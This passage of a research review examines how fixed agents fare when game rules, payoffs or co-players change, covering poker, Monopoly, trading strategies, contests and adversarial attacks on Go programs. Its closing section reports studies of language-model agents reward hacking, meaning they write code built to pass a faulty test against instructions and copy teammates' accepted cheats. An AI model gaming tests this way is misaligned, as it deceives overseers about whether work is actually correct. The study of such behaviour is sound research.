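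The prediction of no change strictly applies only to an agent whose choices depend solely on the stated penalties. A model that also responds to the story might reasonably behave differently when the penalties become trivial. The prompts also differed in more than language, since the Chinese and Arabic versions listed penalties but told the players to maximise a reward. That wording was the same at every scale, so it cannot explain why behaviour changed with scale within a language, though it may have made the change larger or smaller. The English prompt did not have this flaw, and four of the five models were most sensitive to scale in English.

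## What happens when the rules of a richer game change?

In their 2026 study, Kejriwal and colleagues had ten hand-written agents play heads-up Texas Hold'em poker under the normal rules and under each of five rule changes. They ran 1,000 hands per pairing and scored the agents by their share of the cash. The rule changes generally had less effect than the payoff changes in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

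| Change | New rule | Global impact |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanged hands | The players' cards change owners before the showdown | About 0.09 |
| All-in or fold | On the flop, a player must go all-in or fold | About 0.07 |
| Reordered hands | The ranking of hands changes, so a high card may beat a full house | Lower |
| Reordered cards | The ranking of cards changes, so a five may beat an ace | Lower |
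| Royal Texas | The deck contains only tens and above | Lower |

Call and Raise ignore their cards. Call matches any bet it can afford, and Raise doubles it. Call-AT and Raise-AT do the same, except that before the flop they play only a pair of sevens or better, or high cards from ten to ace. Raise-Aggressive plays the same hands as these two but multiplies the bet by ten. Call-TopPair and Call-Flop are further variants. Two "background" agents, V1 and V2, limit their bets according to the strength of their cards and differ only on the turn and the river. The last agent acts at random.

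A rule change can transform an agent's behaviour and still move little money. If Call-AT plays any two cards from ten up, it plays 208 of the 1,326 possible starting hands in a normal deck, or about 16%. In Royal Texas every starting hand qualifies, so Call-AT plays exactly like Call, and Raise-AT like Raise. Yet Royal Texas was one of the three changes with a low global impact. One likely reason is that many hands end in a fold before the showdown, so the ranking of cards cannot decide them. Kejriwal and colleagues suggest instead that the figures are low because they tested fewer agents and changes than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Testing more changes might well reveal a more disruptive one, but it would not alter the figures for these five.

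Global impact counts gains and losses alike, so the figures also don't show whether a change helped or hurt an agent. Exchanging hands should help Call when it meets Call-AT at a showdown, because Call holds an average hand and Call-AT a selected strong one. Kejriwal and colleagues, however, write that the exchange penalises rigid betting patterns such as those of Call and Raise. Luck adds to the impact too, since two runs of the same game with different cards would produce different cash shares. Repeating the default tournament would show how much of the 0.09 is luck.

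### Why the random player scored highest

The random player had the highest average robustness of the ten agents, and its scores hardly varied across rule changes. Kejriwal and colleagues attribute this to the player having no pattern that a new ranking of hands could disrupt. That may explain why its scores were steady, but not why they were high. The measure includes only scores after the change, and the random player was already doing well before it. V1 ended with 0.46 to 0.56 of the cash against most opponents, but only 0.24 against the random player. V2 also did badly against the random player.

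The agents' rules probably explain the random player's high score. From the flop on, six of its nine opponents fold to any all-in, whatever cards they hold, and a seventh, V1, folds to any bet on the turn or the river. A player that sometimes goes all-in for no reason can therefore take the pot from these seven without a showdown, however the hands are ranked. The random player would presumably lose heavily to opponents that call an all-in when their cards are good.

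An agent that ignores the rules does not necessarily play well, or even get steady results. Call and Raise also ignore their cards, but their average shares varied widely for this group, from about 0.45 to 0.55. An agent that folded every hand would get steadier results than either, but it would lose under any rules.

None of the ten agents plays an approximate equilibrium strategy or learned to play from experience. Kejriwal and colleagues conclude that even highly optimised strategies can be surprisingly fragile, but they did not test one in their poker experiment. A strong poker program could be more fragile than these agents, because its bets depend closely on the exact strength of its hand, or less fragile, because a random all-in would not by itself make it fold.

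### Monopoly with new dice, colours and taxes

Kejriwal and Thomas describe three kinds of rule change for Monopoly in their 2025 article on the GNOME simulator. They had already demonstrated the work in late 2020 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, where visitors chose four of the stock agents and watched them play under a changed rule.

The first kind raises the number of dice from two to three, four or five. A player on Park Place normally has a 1 in 36 chance of landing on Boardwalk, two spaces ahead, on the next roll. With three dice this is impossible, because the lowest roll is three. Properties of one colour lie close together, so a monopoly brings in less rent when players move in longer steps. Railroads become relatively attractive because they are ten spaces apart, and the chance of rolling exactly ten rises from 8.3% with two dice to 12.5% with three. Players are also harder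 to bankrupt, because they get round the board faster and collect their $200 for passing Go more often, about every 2.3 turns with five dice compared with every 5.7 turns with two.

The second kind of change gives all the properties the same colour except for one group. The number of possible monopolies falls from eight to two, and one of them requires nearly every property on the board. In Kejriwal and Thomas's example, only Boardwalk and Park Place keep their colour. If different players buy these two, each tries to get the other's property and neither will sell. Nobody can then build anything that would bankrupt the others, and the $200 that players collect each lap keeps everyone in the game. This deadlock arose in most of their runs, which is why such games tend not to end. With the other two kinds of change, games ended after 200 to 500 laps per player.

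The effect of a smaller recolouring depends on which properties change. If only Boardwalk turns lime green, Boardwalk and Park Place each become their own colour group, and the owner of either can start building without buying the other. If both turn lime green, the game is the same as before, provided an agent's software can handle the new colour.

The third kind of change stretches a square over several spaces. Kejriwal and Thomas extend both tax squares to five spaces each, with a tax of $200 per landing. With two dice, a player lands on any given space about once in seven laps. Two tax spaces cost about $57 per lap, and ten cost about $286, which is more than a player receives for passing Go. An agent that spends its cash as freely as before is much more likely to go bankrupt. If the stretched square is a property instead, its expected rent increases several times over, and it becomes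 worth buying even at a steep premium.

Bercasio and colleagues measured the effect of changes like these. Their baseline agent, trained by reinforcement learning, won 69.4% of its games against three identical rule-based opponents before the rules changed. Ten of their twelve rule changes reduced the agent's wins, by between 15% and 99.9%, all above their 9% threshold for a large effect. The other two increased its wins, by about 5% and 15%. Paying players $1,000 for passing Go cut its wins by about a fifth, perhaps because richer opponents survive high rents. Two changes made the agent's training a handicap, as it won fewer than 3% of its games, while four equally good players would each win 25%.

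Bercasio and colleagues also tested a trained agent in VizDoom, a research version of the shooting game Doom, where it normally won 99.1% of its games. When it lost a health point every seven turns, whatever it did, it still won 52.6%. When it lost two points each time it rotated, it won 0.4%. When each rotation took it an extra 15 degrees to the left, it lost all 1,000 games. The most damaging changes altered the effect of an action the agent relied on. Because they selected changes for their effect on the agent, these results do not show how common such damage is.

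### What staying fixed costs in Monopoly

*An Architecture for Novelty Handling in a Multi-Agent Stochastic Environment* (Thai, Shen and colleagues, 2022) compares adaptive and non-adaptive versions of one Monopoly agent to estimate how much of such a loss is avoidable. Both versions choose moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible continuations and estimates how good each one is. The non-adaptive version continues to simulate the old rules. The adaptive version predicts the next state of the board and compares it with the real one. If they differ, it looks for a new value of some rule, such as the fine for leaving jail, that would explain the difference, and plans with it.

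Before any change, the agent won 76.5% of its games. The table shows the percentage it won afterwards, against an opponent that knew about the change.

| What changes | Example | Adaptive | Non-adaptive | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of an action | The bank pays 75% of a property's value instead of 50% | 79.9 | 73.2 | 6.7 |
| Condition for an action | Players may not build on one colour | 82.1 | 68.0 | 14.1 |
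| Event that a state triggers | Players start with randomly assigned properties | 74.9 | 67.6 | 7.3 |
| Things in the game | Some squares swap places and stretch | 75.5 | 68.8 | 6.7 |

The non-adaptive version's win rate fell by 3 to 9 percentage points from its old level and finished 7 to 14 points behind the adaptive version's. This is the most direct estimate of how much staying fixed hurts performance in Monopoly. The loss is moderate, since the non-adaptive version still won more than two thirds of its games. Thai and colleagues see little difference between the two versions, and add that some changes, such as a new resale price for houses, can have minimal effects on the game. The results in the last two rows are uncertain, with margins of up to 11 points either way.

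Adaptive agents performed less consistently when independent evaluators chose the changes and kept them secret. The agent that Gopalakrishnan and colleagues built won 76.5% of its games under the normal rules and 94.4% after medium-difficulty changes to attributes such as rents, but only 28.9% after hard changes that introduced new kinds of objects or actions. The best competing agent won only 63.6% of its games under the normal rules but 43.2% after those hard changes. Performance under the normal rules was therefore a poor predictor of which agent would cope best. Detection was also a poor predictor, since Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' agent correctly detected 48% of the hard changes to objects or actions, a higher rate than for hard changes to the board's layout, which it handled well.

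A later agent, described in *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (Thai, Verma and colleagues, 2023), was more reliable. Tested on nine groups of hidden changes, it detected every change in eight groups and 80% in the ninth, with no false alarms. Its scores correspond to win rates of between 74% and 99%, compared with 65% for the baseline. The results do not include a non-adaptive version of the same agent, so they provide little evidence of how much performance an agent loses by staying fixed. Some of the agent's lead over the baseline may come from better play rather than adaptation.

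### Language models that can read the new rules

Unlike most of the fixed agents described so far, a language model can read the new rules in its prompt, but it still has to work out what they imply.

In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) tested this with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, using the "11-20 game". Two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they request. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20 shekels. Someone who expects the other player to request 20 should therefore request 19, someone who expects 19 should request 18, and so on. Economists call the number of such steps a player's level of reasoning.

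Without further instructions, GPT-4o requested 19 in 87% of 1,000 trials. It also overwhelmingly requested 19 in two variants with different payoffs. In the "costless" variant, any request below 20 pays 17 plus the possible bonus, so requesting less than 19 doesn't reduce the payment. In the "cycle" variant, a player also earns the bonus by requesting 20 when the other requests 11. Manning and Horton give people's choices in Arad and Rubinstein's original experiments, from which one can calculate what a request of 19 would have earned against those people.

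| Version | Average earnings from requesting 19 | Best request | Average earnings from the best request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 20.2 | 17 | 23.0 |
| Costless | 20.0 | 18 | 25.0 |
| Cycle | 21.6 | 18 | 27.4 |

GPT-4o's usual answer has a regret of 2.8 shekels in the basic game and 5.0 and 5.8 in the variants. The prompt included the new payoffs, but the model mostly gave the same answer.

Manning and Horton wanted to predict people's choices rather than to win. They gave copies of GPT-4o instructions such as "You vary between a 1, 2, and 3-level thinker" and looked for the mixture of copies that best matched human choices in the basic game. They measured the mismatch by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Their mixture reduced the divergence from 2.7 to 0.3 in the basic game. Without further tuning, it also reduced the divergence from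 0.93 to 0.15 in the costless variant and from 0.95 to 0.28 in the cycle variant. They built a second mixture from copies told to always pick a particular number. It matched the basic game perfectly but predicted both variants worse than GPT-4o did without instructions. An instruction to pick 17 also can't be followed in a new game with choices from 1 to 10.

They then drew 1,500 games at random from a set of 883,320 and had 4,500 people play them. In the average game, the mixture of reasoning levels gave people's actual choices 1.54 times the probability that GPT-4o gave them without instructions and 1.38 times the probability from a Nash equilibrium. A fixed instruction can therefore carry over to unfamiliar games if it describes a way of reasoning instead of a move. But these agents also imitate people's mistakes, so accurate predictions do not imply high earnings.

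In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) argues that a model's depth of reasoning is fixed. Teo tested Qwen 2.5 models, released in 2024, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In one game, players choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. The largest model answered 44.44, which is two thirds of two thirds of 100, at every temperature, the setting that controls randomness. People's answers averaged about 37 and varied widely.

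In the other game, four players receive 20 tokens in each of ten rounds and decide how many to put into a common pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player, so the group gains from contributions but each player earns more by keeping the tokens. People's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, whereas the models' average contributions rose slightly at every model size. The largest instruction-tuned version contributed more when the prompt described a game of indefinite length. But when the prompt identified the last round, it almost always contributed its usual amount, even though the other players could no longer retaliate. Teo concludes that the models recall a level of reasoning associated with the type of game instead of computing one from the situation. If that is right, they may overlook a rule change that leaves the game looking familiar. The evidence comes from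 a working draft that tested a single model family, and Teo notes that larger models in another benchmark did defect in the last round.

A model's internal activity can also contain useful information about its opponent even when the model plays badly. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tested Llama 3.1 70B (2024), Qwen3 32B (2025) and gpt-oss 20B (2025) in repeated games with two actions and random payoffs, against opponents who mixed their actions in fixed proportions. They trained a linear probe, a simple statistical tool, to estimate the opponent's strategy from a model's internal activity just before each move. The best reply to this estimate would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. Llama's play covered 34% of the distance between random and optimal earnings, and acting on the estimate would have closed 96%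 of the remaining gap.

One cause was a preference for the letter A. The model often gave action A a probability above 90% when A was the best reply, but gave B a much lower probability when B was best. Swapping the two letters can therefore change how well the model plays, even though the game stays the same. Stating the estimate in the prompt reduced this bias but did not consistently raise earnings. In the newer GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between beliefs and actions largely disappeared in games with two actions but returned with three. The weakness therefore seems to shrink as models improve, so the results for older models probably overstate it for the best models of late 2026.

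### Does fragility prove the need for adaptation?

Kejriwal and colleagues argue that agents need to learn because fixed strategies are fragile. This follows only if an adaptive agent would have done better under the same changes. Their poker experiment did not test this because it included no adaptive agent. The Monopoly comparison by Thai, Shen and colleagues supports it, but the benefit of adapting was moderate.

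One reply is that many changes are harmless. Three of the five poker changes had little effect, and some changes to Monopoly make no difference at all. The benefit of adaptation therefore has to outweigh any harm it does in games where nothing important has changed. In the Monopoly comparison, adaptation raised the win rate by 8.7 points on average. Suppose that such a change affects one game in ten. Adaptation would then be worthwhile only if it lowered the win rate by less than about one percentage point in each of the other nine, for instance through false alarms. The case for adaptation is much stronger if changes are frequent or a single failure has very serious consequences.

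Another reply is that adaptation introduces its own errors. Thai and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that their agent may be unable to tell which of two simultaneous changes caused what it observes. It also cannot detect some changes until it takes a particular action. For example, an agent that has just built a hotel is probably winning and has no reason to sell it, so it may never discover that the resale price has changed. It could try such actions deliberately, but it would play worse while exploring. These problems limit the benefit of adaptation, but they do not show that a fixed agent would do better.

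If an agent responds to its experience, its opponents can influence it. Sobotka and colleagues found that, by round 15, the opponent's first and most recent moves were the easiest to recover from Llama's internal activity, and those in the middle were the hardest. They suggest that an opponent could cooperate at first, exploit the model in the middle rounds and cooperate again towards the end, without much lasting penalty, but they did not test this. Fixed strategies are exploitable too. In the poker results, agents that always folded to an all-in could lose pots to a player choosing its actions at random.

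## What happens when the other agents change?

Even if the payoffs and rules stay the same, an agent's environment changes when its co-players do. Let A(i, m) again be agent i's score against co-player m, this time in points, and let x_m be the share of its matches that it plays against m. Its expected score is then

score of i = Σ x_m · A(i, m), summed over all m

Changing the mix of co-players changes only the weights x_m, but that can reverse the ranking of two strategies. With the default payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Tit for Tat scores 600 points in 100 rounds against Cooperator or another Tit for Tat. Defector scores 1,000 against Cooperator and 109 against Tit for Tat. Suppose a fraction q of the co-players use Tit for Tat and the rest always cooperate. Defector then averages 1,000 − 891q points, which is less than Tit for Tat's 600 when q is above about 0.45. If the rest always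 defect instead, Tit for Tat scores higher than Defector when q exceeds 1/492.

A designer who knows the scores A(i, m) can work out how a new mix of known co-players would affect an agent. An unfamiliar co-player is harder to plan for because nobody has measured the agent's score against it.

### The trader that was supposed to be best

Some of the largest experiments on this effect took place in simulated financial markets. Most used a continuous double auction, in which buyers can announce bids and sellers asking prices at any time, and anyone can accept. Each trader has a private limit price, which is the most a buyer may pay or the least a seller may accept. A trader's profit is the difference between its limit price and the price of the deal. In theory, prices settle at the equilibrium, where the supply and demand curves cross.

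*Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate* (Snashall and Cliff, 2019) traces a series of trading strategies for this market. ZIC (1993) quotes random prices, but never one that would lose it money. ZIP (1997) uses simple machine learning to adjust its prices. GDX (2002), from IBM, uses the market's history to estimate how likely each price is to be accepted, and plans ahead. The Adaptive-Aggressive trader, or AA (2006), estimates the equilibrium price and how far recent deals have been from it, and adjusts its profit margin accordingly.

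The last three change their prices as they trade, but the rule for changing them is fixed, as is the Q-learners' update rule in the Prisoner's Dilemma. None of them switches to another strategy when its co-players change.

AA's inventor, Vytelingum, published results from fewer than 30,000 simulated trials, in which AA beat GDX and ZIP by small margins. For about a decade, researchers regarded AA as the best published strategy. Snashall and Cliff credit a 2015 master's thesis by Vach with the first public doubts. In one of Vach's markets, a single ZIP trader among five AA traders reached an efficiency of 99.5%, against 88.5% for the AA traders. Vach also tried 25 mixes of AA, GDX and ZIP. GDX did best in 14, AA in 10 and ZIP in one.

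Snashall and Cliff then tested AA in markets that also contained GDX, a variant of ZIP called ASAD, and either ZIP or ZIC. They ran 100 trials of every possible mix, with 16 buyers and 16 sellers in each market. Sixteen traders can be divided among four strategies in 455 ways, even if each strategy must have at least one, so the full set of tests came to more than a million market sessions. The table shows how much of the maximum expected profit AA and GDX earned, averaged over all mixes.

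| Market | Fourth strategy | AA | GDX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, all orders renewed together | ZIP | 99.7% | 98.9% |
| Stable, all orders renewed together | ZIC | 95.1% | 95.8% |
| Stable, orders renewed at random times | ZIP | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| Stable, orders renewed at random times | ZIC | 95.3% | 98.2% |
| Sudden or continuous price shifts | ZIP | 90.0% | 93.8% |
| Sudden or continuous price shifts | ZIC | 85.1% | 89.8% |

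The first two rows differ only in the fourth strategy, yet replacing ZIP with ZIC puts GDX ahead of AA. GDX's lead is clearer when prices shift, as it scored higher than AA in all nine of those markets, whichever strategy was fourth.

Snashall and Cliff attribute AA's earlier reputation to too few trials. The range of mixes probably mattered more than the number of trials, since more trials with one mix would only have measured the result for that mix more precisely. Their averages also give every mix equal weight, so AA could still be the best choice for a market whose composition the designer knows.

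### Slow traders and a rule that gives its profit away

These sessions ran in a simulator called BSE, which pauses the market while a trader computes its next price. GDX took 78 microseconds on average to respond to new information, while AA, ASAD and ZIP took five or six, but because of the pause, GDX's slowness did not put it at a disadvantage. Rollins and Cliff (2020), in *Which Trading Agent is Best?*, built a version in which traders run in parallel, so the market can move while a slow trader is still calculating. They tested four pairings with a moving equilibrium price, and three of the four results reversed.

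*Methods Matter* (Cliff and Rollins, 2020) extended the comparison to all 15 pairings of six strategies. Its 1,140,000 sessions covered each pairing in 19 proportions, from 1:19 to 19:1, with both a constant and a moving equilibrium price. A strategy wins a session if its traders make more profit on average than the other strategy's traders.

Two of the six strategies are almost trivial. SHVR ("Shaver") improves on the best current price by a penny if its limit allows. GVWY ("Giveaway") always quotes its own limit price, but it can still make a profit because when a new quote meets an earlier one, the deal takes place at the earlier price. If a GVWY buyer has a limit of 100 and a seller is already asking for 90, the buyer bids 100, pays 90 and makes a profit of 10.

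The table gives the percentage of sessions won by the first strategy in each pair.

| Pair | Sequential, constant price | Parallel, constant price | Sequential, moving price | Parallel, moving price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA v. ZIP | 71 | 65 | 80 | 49 |
| AA v. GDX | 60 | 51 | 81 | 46 |
| GDX v. ZIP | 83 | 45 | 68 | 26 |
| GDX v. ZIC | 72 | 56 | 58 | 46 |
| GVWY v. GDX | 35 | 59 | 58 | 71 |
| GDX v. SHVR | 40 | 79 | 20 | 86 |
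| SHVR v. GVWY | 60 | 59 | 60 | 56 |

These results partly support AA's reputation. When the price was constant, AA won at least half of its sessions against each of the other five strategies, even with parallel timing, although its lead over GDX may have been due to chance. With both parallel timing and a moving price, AA lost to ZIP and GDX.

In the parallel simulator, the last three rows form a cycle in which GVWY beats GDX, GDX beats SHVR, and SHVR beats GVWY. No ranking from best to worst can represent these results, however many sessions the researchers run.

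The ratio of the two competing strategies also matters. Rollins and Cliff found that in both simulators GDX beat ZIC when GDX traders were the minority and lost when they were the majority. With parallel timing, AA could beat ZIP when there were few AA traders, but not once they made up more than half of the market. A strategy that does well while it is rare may therefore stop doing well if its success leads others to adopt it.

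The parallel results also depend on how efficient the code is. Snashall and Cliff say they wrote GDX to be easy to read and that look-up tables might make it faster. A faster GDX could win some of the sessions it lost without any change to its strategy. Win counts also leave out how much profit the traders made, so GVWY's success against GDX does not show that GVWY would earn more in a market with many strategies.

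### Agents and tasks that come and go

The number of traders stays constant during these sessions, but in the MOASEI contests, agents or tasks appear and disappear during play. *Inaugural MOASEI Competition at AAMAS'2025* (Patino, Redder and colleagues, 2025) describes three tracks. In the wildfire track, fires spread and firefighters drop out when they run out of suppressant. In the cybersecurity track, network attackers and defenders can lose and regain their connection. In the ride-sharing track, passengers appear over time.

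Eleven teams registered and four submitted entries, none for ride-sharing. The organisers tested each entry on three configurations they had withheld from the teams, and compared it with simple fixed rules. The main measure was average total reward per episode. The organisers also recorded how often agents took each kind of action and, for wildfires, how many fires burned out.

In the wildfire track, the team loses one point for each fire that burns out. It gains 2^n points for each fire it extinguishes, where n is the number of firefighters required.

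| Wildfire policy | Configuration 1 | Configuration 2 | Configuration 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Tehran (convolutional network) | 5.27 | 6.53 | −0.39 | 11.41 |
| Markov Mayhem (graph network) | 5.18 | 6.48 | −0.30 | 11.36 |
| Fixed rule: fight the smallest fire | 5.23 | 6.46 | −0.34 | 11.35 |
| BIT Student (policy refined by a language model) | 3.75 | 3.97 | crashed | 7.71 |
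| Fixed rule: fight the largest fire | 4.52 | 3.26 | −2.80 | 4.98 |
| Random actions | −1.23 | −2.38 | −4.27 | −7.88 |

The two neural networks tied for first place, but neither was significantly better than the rule of fighting the smallest fire. Both networks and this rule scored slightly below zero in the third configuration, which had by far the most openness. The networks therefore showed no special ability to cope with openness. The choice of fixed rule mattered much more, since fighting the largest fire earned less than half as much in total as fighting the smallest.

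The cybersecurity track had a single entry, Zana Cyber, which chose its actions by weighted scoring. It earned 1,516 points, compared with 1,374 for a rule that repairs the least compromised part of the network and 1,194 for one that repairs the most compromised part. Neither difference was statistically significant. Monitoring made up 7.9% of Zana Cyber's actions and repairs made up 3.9%, compared with 2.8% and about 6.6% for the two rules.

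Nobody entered the 2026 wildfire track with changing equipment, so the contests have not yet produced results on changing capabilities. In ride-sharing, Patino and colleagues report that a second greedy rule also beat the replanning entry, delivering 14.54 passengers per episode against the entry's 13.62, while two first-come-first-served rules delivered only 10 to 11. The entry's results were steady, with averages between 13.1 and 14.9 in all six configurations. The organisers draw no broad conclusions from a contest with one entry.

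*PLATO* makes a broader comparison in the same wildfire simulator, testing its own method against three older learning methods and two fixed rules. The table shows the average reward per episode when fires ignite at random and firefighters leave to refill their suppressant.

| Setting | PLATO | Best older learning method | Rule: weakest fire | Rule: strongest fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 grid | 112.8 | 59.8 | 70.4 | 24.2 |
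| 3 × 3 grid, fires also spread | 80.5 | 47.2 | 37.4 | 13.9 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 228.8 | 128.6 | 137.4 | 161.2 |
| 4 × 4 grid, fires also spread | 149.4 | 74.4 | 49.4 | 80.6 |

In three of the four settings, one of the fixed rules beat all three older learning methods. But a designer would have had to know which rule to pick, because fighting the weakest fire was better on the small grid and fighting the strongest was better on the large one. PLATO's policy, which is also fixed after training, beat both rules in every setting shown. These results suggest that a simple rule is a strong baseline, but that a better fixed policy is possible.

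### Unfamiliar partners in the Concordia contest

Language-model agents may also have to deal with partners whose habits they don't know. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) reports on a 2024 contest that tested how well they do so. The contest used Concordia, a text-based simulator in which agents describe what they want to do and a "game master" program decides what happens. It had five settings: a reality show built around games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, friends choosing a pub, merchants haggling over prices, workers deciding whether to strike, and two villages negotiating an alliance against raiders.

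The organisers varied the mix of agents in two ways. In resident mode, most players were copies of the submitted agent, and a few were background agents written by the organisers. This tested whether the copies kept cooperating when outsiders joined them. In visitor mode, most players were background agents, so the submitted agent had to recognise their conventions and fit in.

All entries used the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. Teams supplied only the code around it, such as code for memory, calculations and processing observations. There were 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted agents. Teams developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested them on 14 held-out scenarios with different places, times and background agents. The highest-ranked entries also played with each other.

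Smith and colleagues scaled the scores so that 0 was the theoretical minimum in each scenario and 1 the maximum. The average was 0.43, though in one scenario it approached 0.9. Only five agents did significantly better than a baseline called the rational agent.

Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the skills they thought it required. Agents scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios where they had to persuade others, follow conventions, negotiate, coordinate or discourage antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their skill at persuasion, while the weakest agents were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour. Game records also showed agents losing track of the task, making selfish decisions and departing from the strategy in their own code.

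It is unclear how much of this weakness came from the unfamiliar partners. Several participants reported that their agents had scored markedly higher on the public scenarios, which suggests that the agents were fitted too closely to those scenarios. But the places, times and numbers of players changed along with the partners, so the contest can't separate these causes. The theoretical maximum may also have been out of reach in scenarios with uncooperative background agents, so better play might not have closed the whole gap between the average of 0.43 and the maximum of 1. Gemma 2 is also a small model from 2024, so its scores are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

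### Searching for an opponent that wins

The contest organisers chose background agents without knowing the entries' weaknesses. An attacker with unlimited play against a frozen policy, however, can search for its weaknesses, and the policy will not change in response.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) defines the worst case as the largest regret over all combinations of environment and co-player. A small example shows why searching the combinations is important. The numbers are the agent's regret.

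| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Environment 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-player A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| Co-player B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| Co-player C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |

Environment 3 has the highest average regret of the environments, and co-player C has the highest of the co-players, but combining them gives a regret of only 0.4. The worst combination is co-player A in environment 1, with 0.6. Samvelyan found the same pattern in trained agents that played laser tag and raced cars. Testing new rules only against familiar opponents, and new opponents only under familiar rules, can therefore miss the most damaging combination.

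In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues ran such a search in Go, training an opponent against a frozen copy of KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It won by luring KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then capturing the ring, rather than by playing Go well. This apparently worked because KataGo misjudged how safe such groups were. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat strong Go programs without help from a computer.

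An exact equilibrium strategy would not have this kind of weakness. KataGo learned by playing against itself, which made it extremely strong against ordinary opponents but left it far from an equilibrium.

Defences have had limited success. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024): training on positions that feature the attack, repeated training against newly found attackers, and a different network architecture. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers defeated all three. Most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring. Later Go programs may be more robust than the ones in these experiments, so the win rates may not apply to the programs of late 2026.

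In simulated football, Samvelyan searched for situations that expose weaknesses in TiZero, a trained policy, instead of training a new opponent. The search method, MADRID, divides the pitch into 160 cells by ball position. For each cell, it stores a starting situation in which TiZero has high regret, estimated using a reference policy. It repeatedly alters stored situations and keeps a new version if its regret is higher. The search found various weaknesses, including one involving the offside rule.

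This kind of map is more useful to a designer than a single winning opponent because it shows where on the pitch the policy is weak. But the estimates depend on the reference policies, so the search will underestimate the regret if a reference policy makes the same mistake as TiZero.

### When cheating spreads among frozen models

Co-players can change a frozen agent's behavior as well as its payoff. Language models, for example, can respond to other agents' behavior in ways their developers did not intend. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models, all with fixed weights.

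The agents solved programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so correct code failed it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. A cheating agent violated its instructions by writing code designed to pass the faulty test. This is a form of reward hacking, earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading.

Agents using GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in 7% of cases when they worked alone. In teams, they could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, each labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In a further experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record.

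| Model | No accepted cheat | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Besides teammates, the team instructions also led agents to cheat. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of the team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated after Vaid removed it from their instructions.

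An accepted cheat may influence other agents by signalling permission or by showing them a method that works. The same cheat spread much more when the record labelled it accepted than when it was labelled rejected or had no label, and adding a line saying an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. This supports the permission explanation. But most agents copied even a cheat labelled rejected, which suggests the working code also mattered, since every honest solution failed the faulty test.

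Catching cheats therefore gave limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest teammates worked better if they came early enough. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the earlier cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record already marked it as accepted. In another experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

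Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous submissions of six neighbours without labels. A single planted agent cheated in every round. Among the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Three rounds after cheating first spread, the overall rate had risen from 11% to 30%. In networks where honest agents posted warnings, the rate was 12%.

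The evidence on whether the habit lasts is mixed. Among agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents who had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Much of the effect seems to depend on what remains in an agent's input, as expected if its weights do not change.

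The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar case among agents proving theorems. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where agents looking for good techniques found fraudulent ones. In most of Vaid's experiments, by contrast, the first cheat was planted, and all the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test. These experiments show how cheating can spread once it has started, but not how often it would start in ordinary use.

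Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid notes that in another study, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the setting. Testing GPT-5.6 Luna on its own would have shown a cheating rate of 7%, with little sign that the rate would rise to 94% when a teammate's cheat was accepted. Vaid recommends that evaluators also test models with other agents' graded work in view.

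## Which choices at design time make a fixed strategy hold up?

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum expected payoff, even against an opponent that has searched for its weaknesses. This guarantee holds only in the game for which the designers computed the strategy, so they also need to know how much of the guarantee remains if the game changes.

### How far a guarantee can fall

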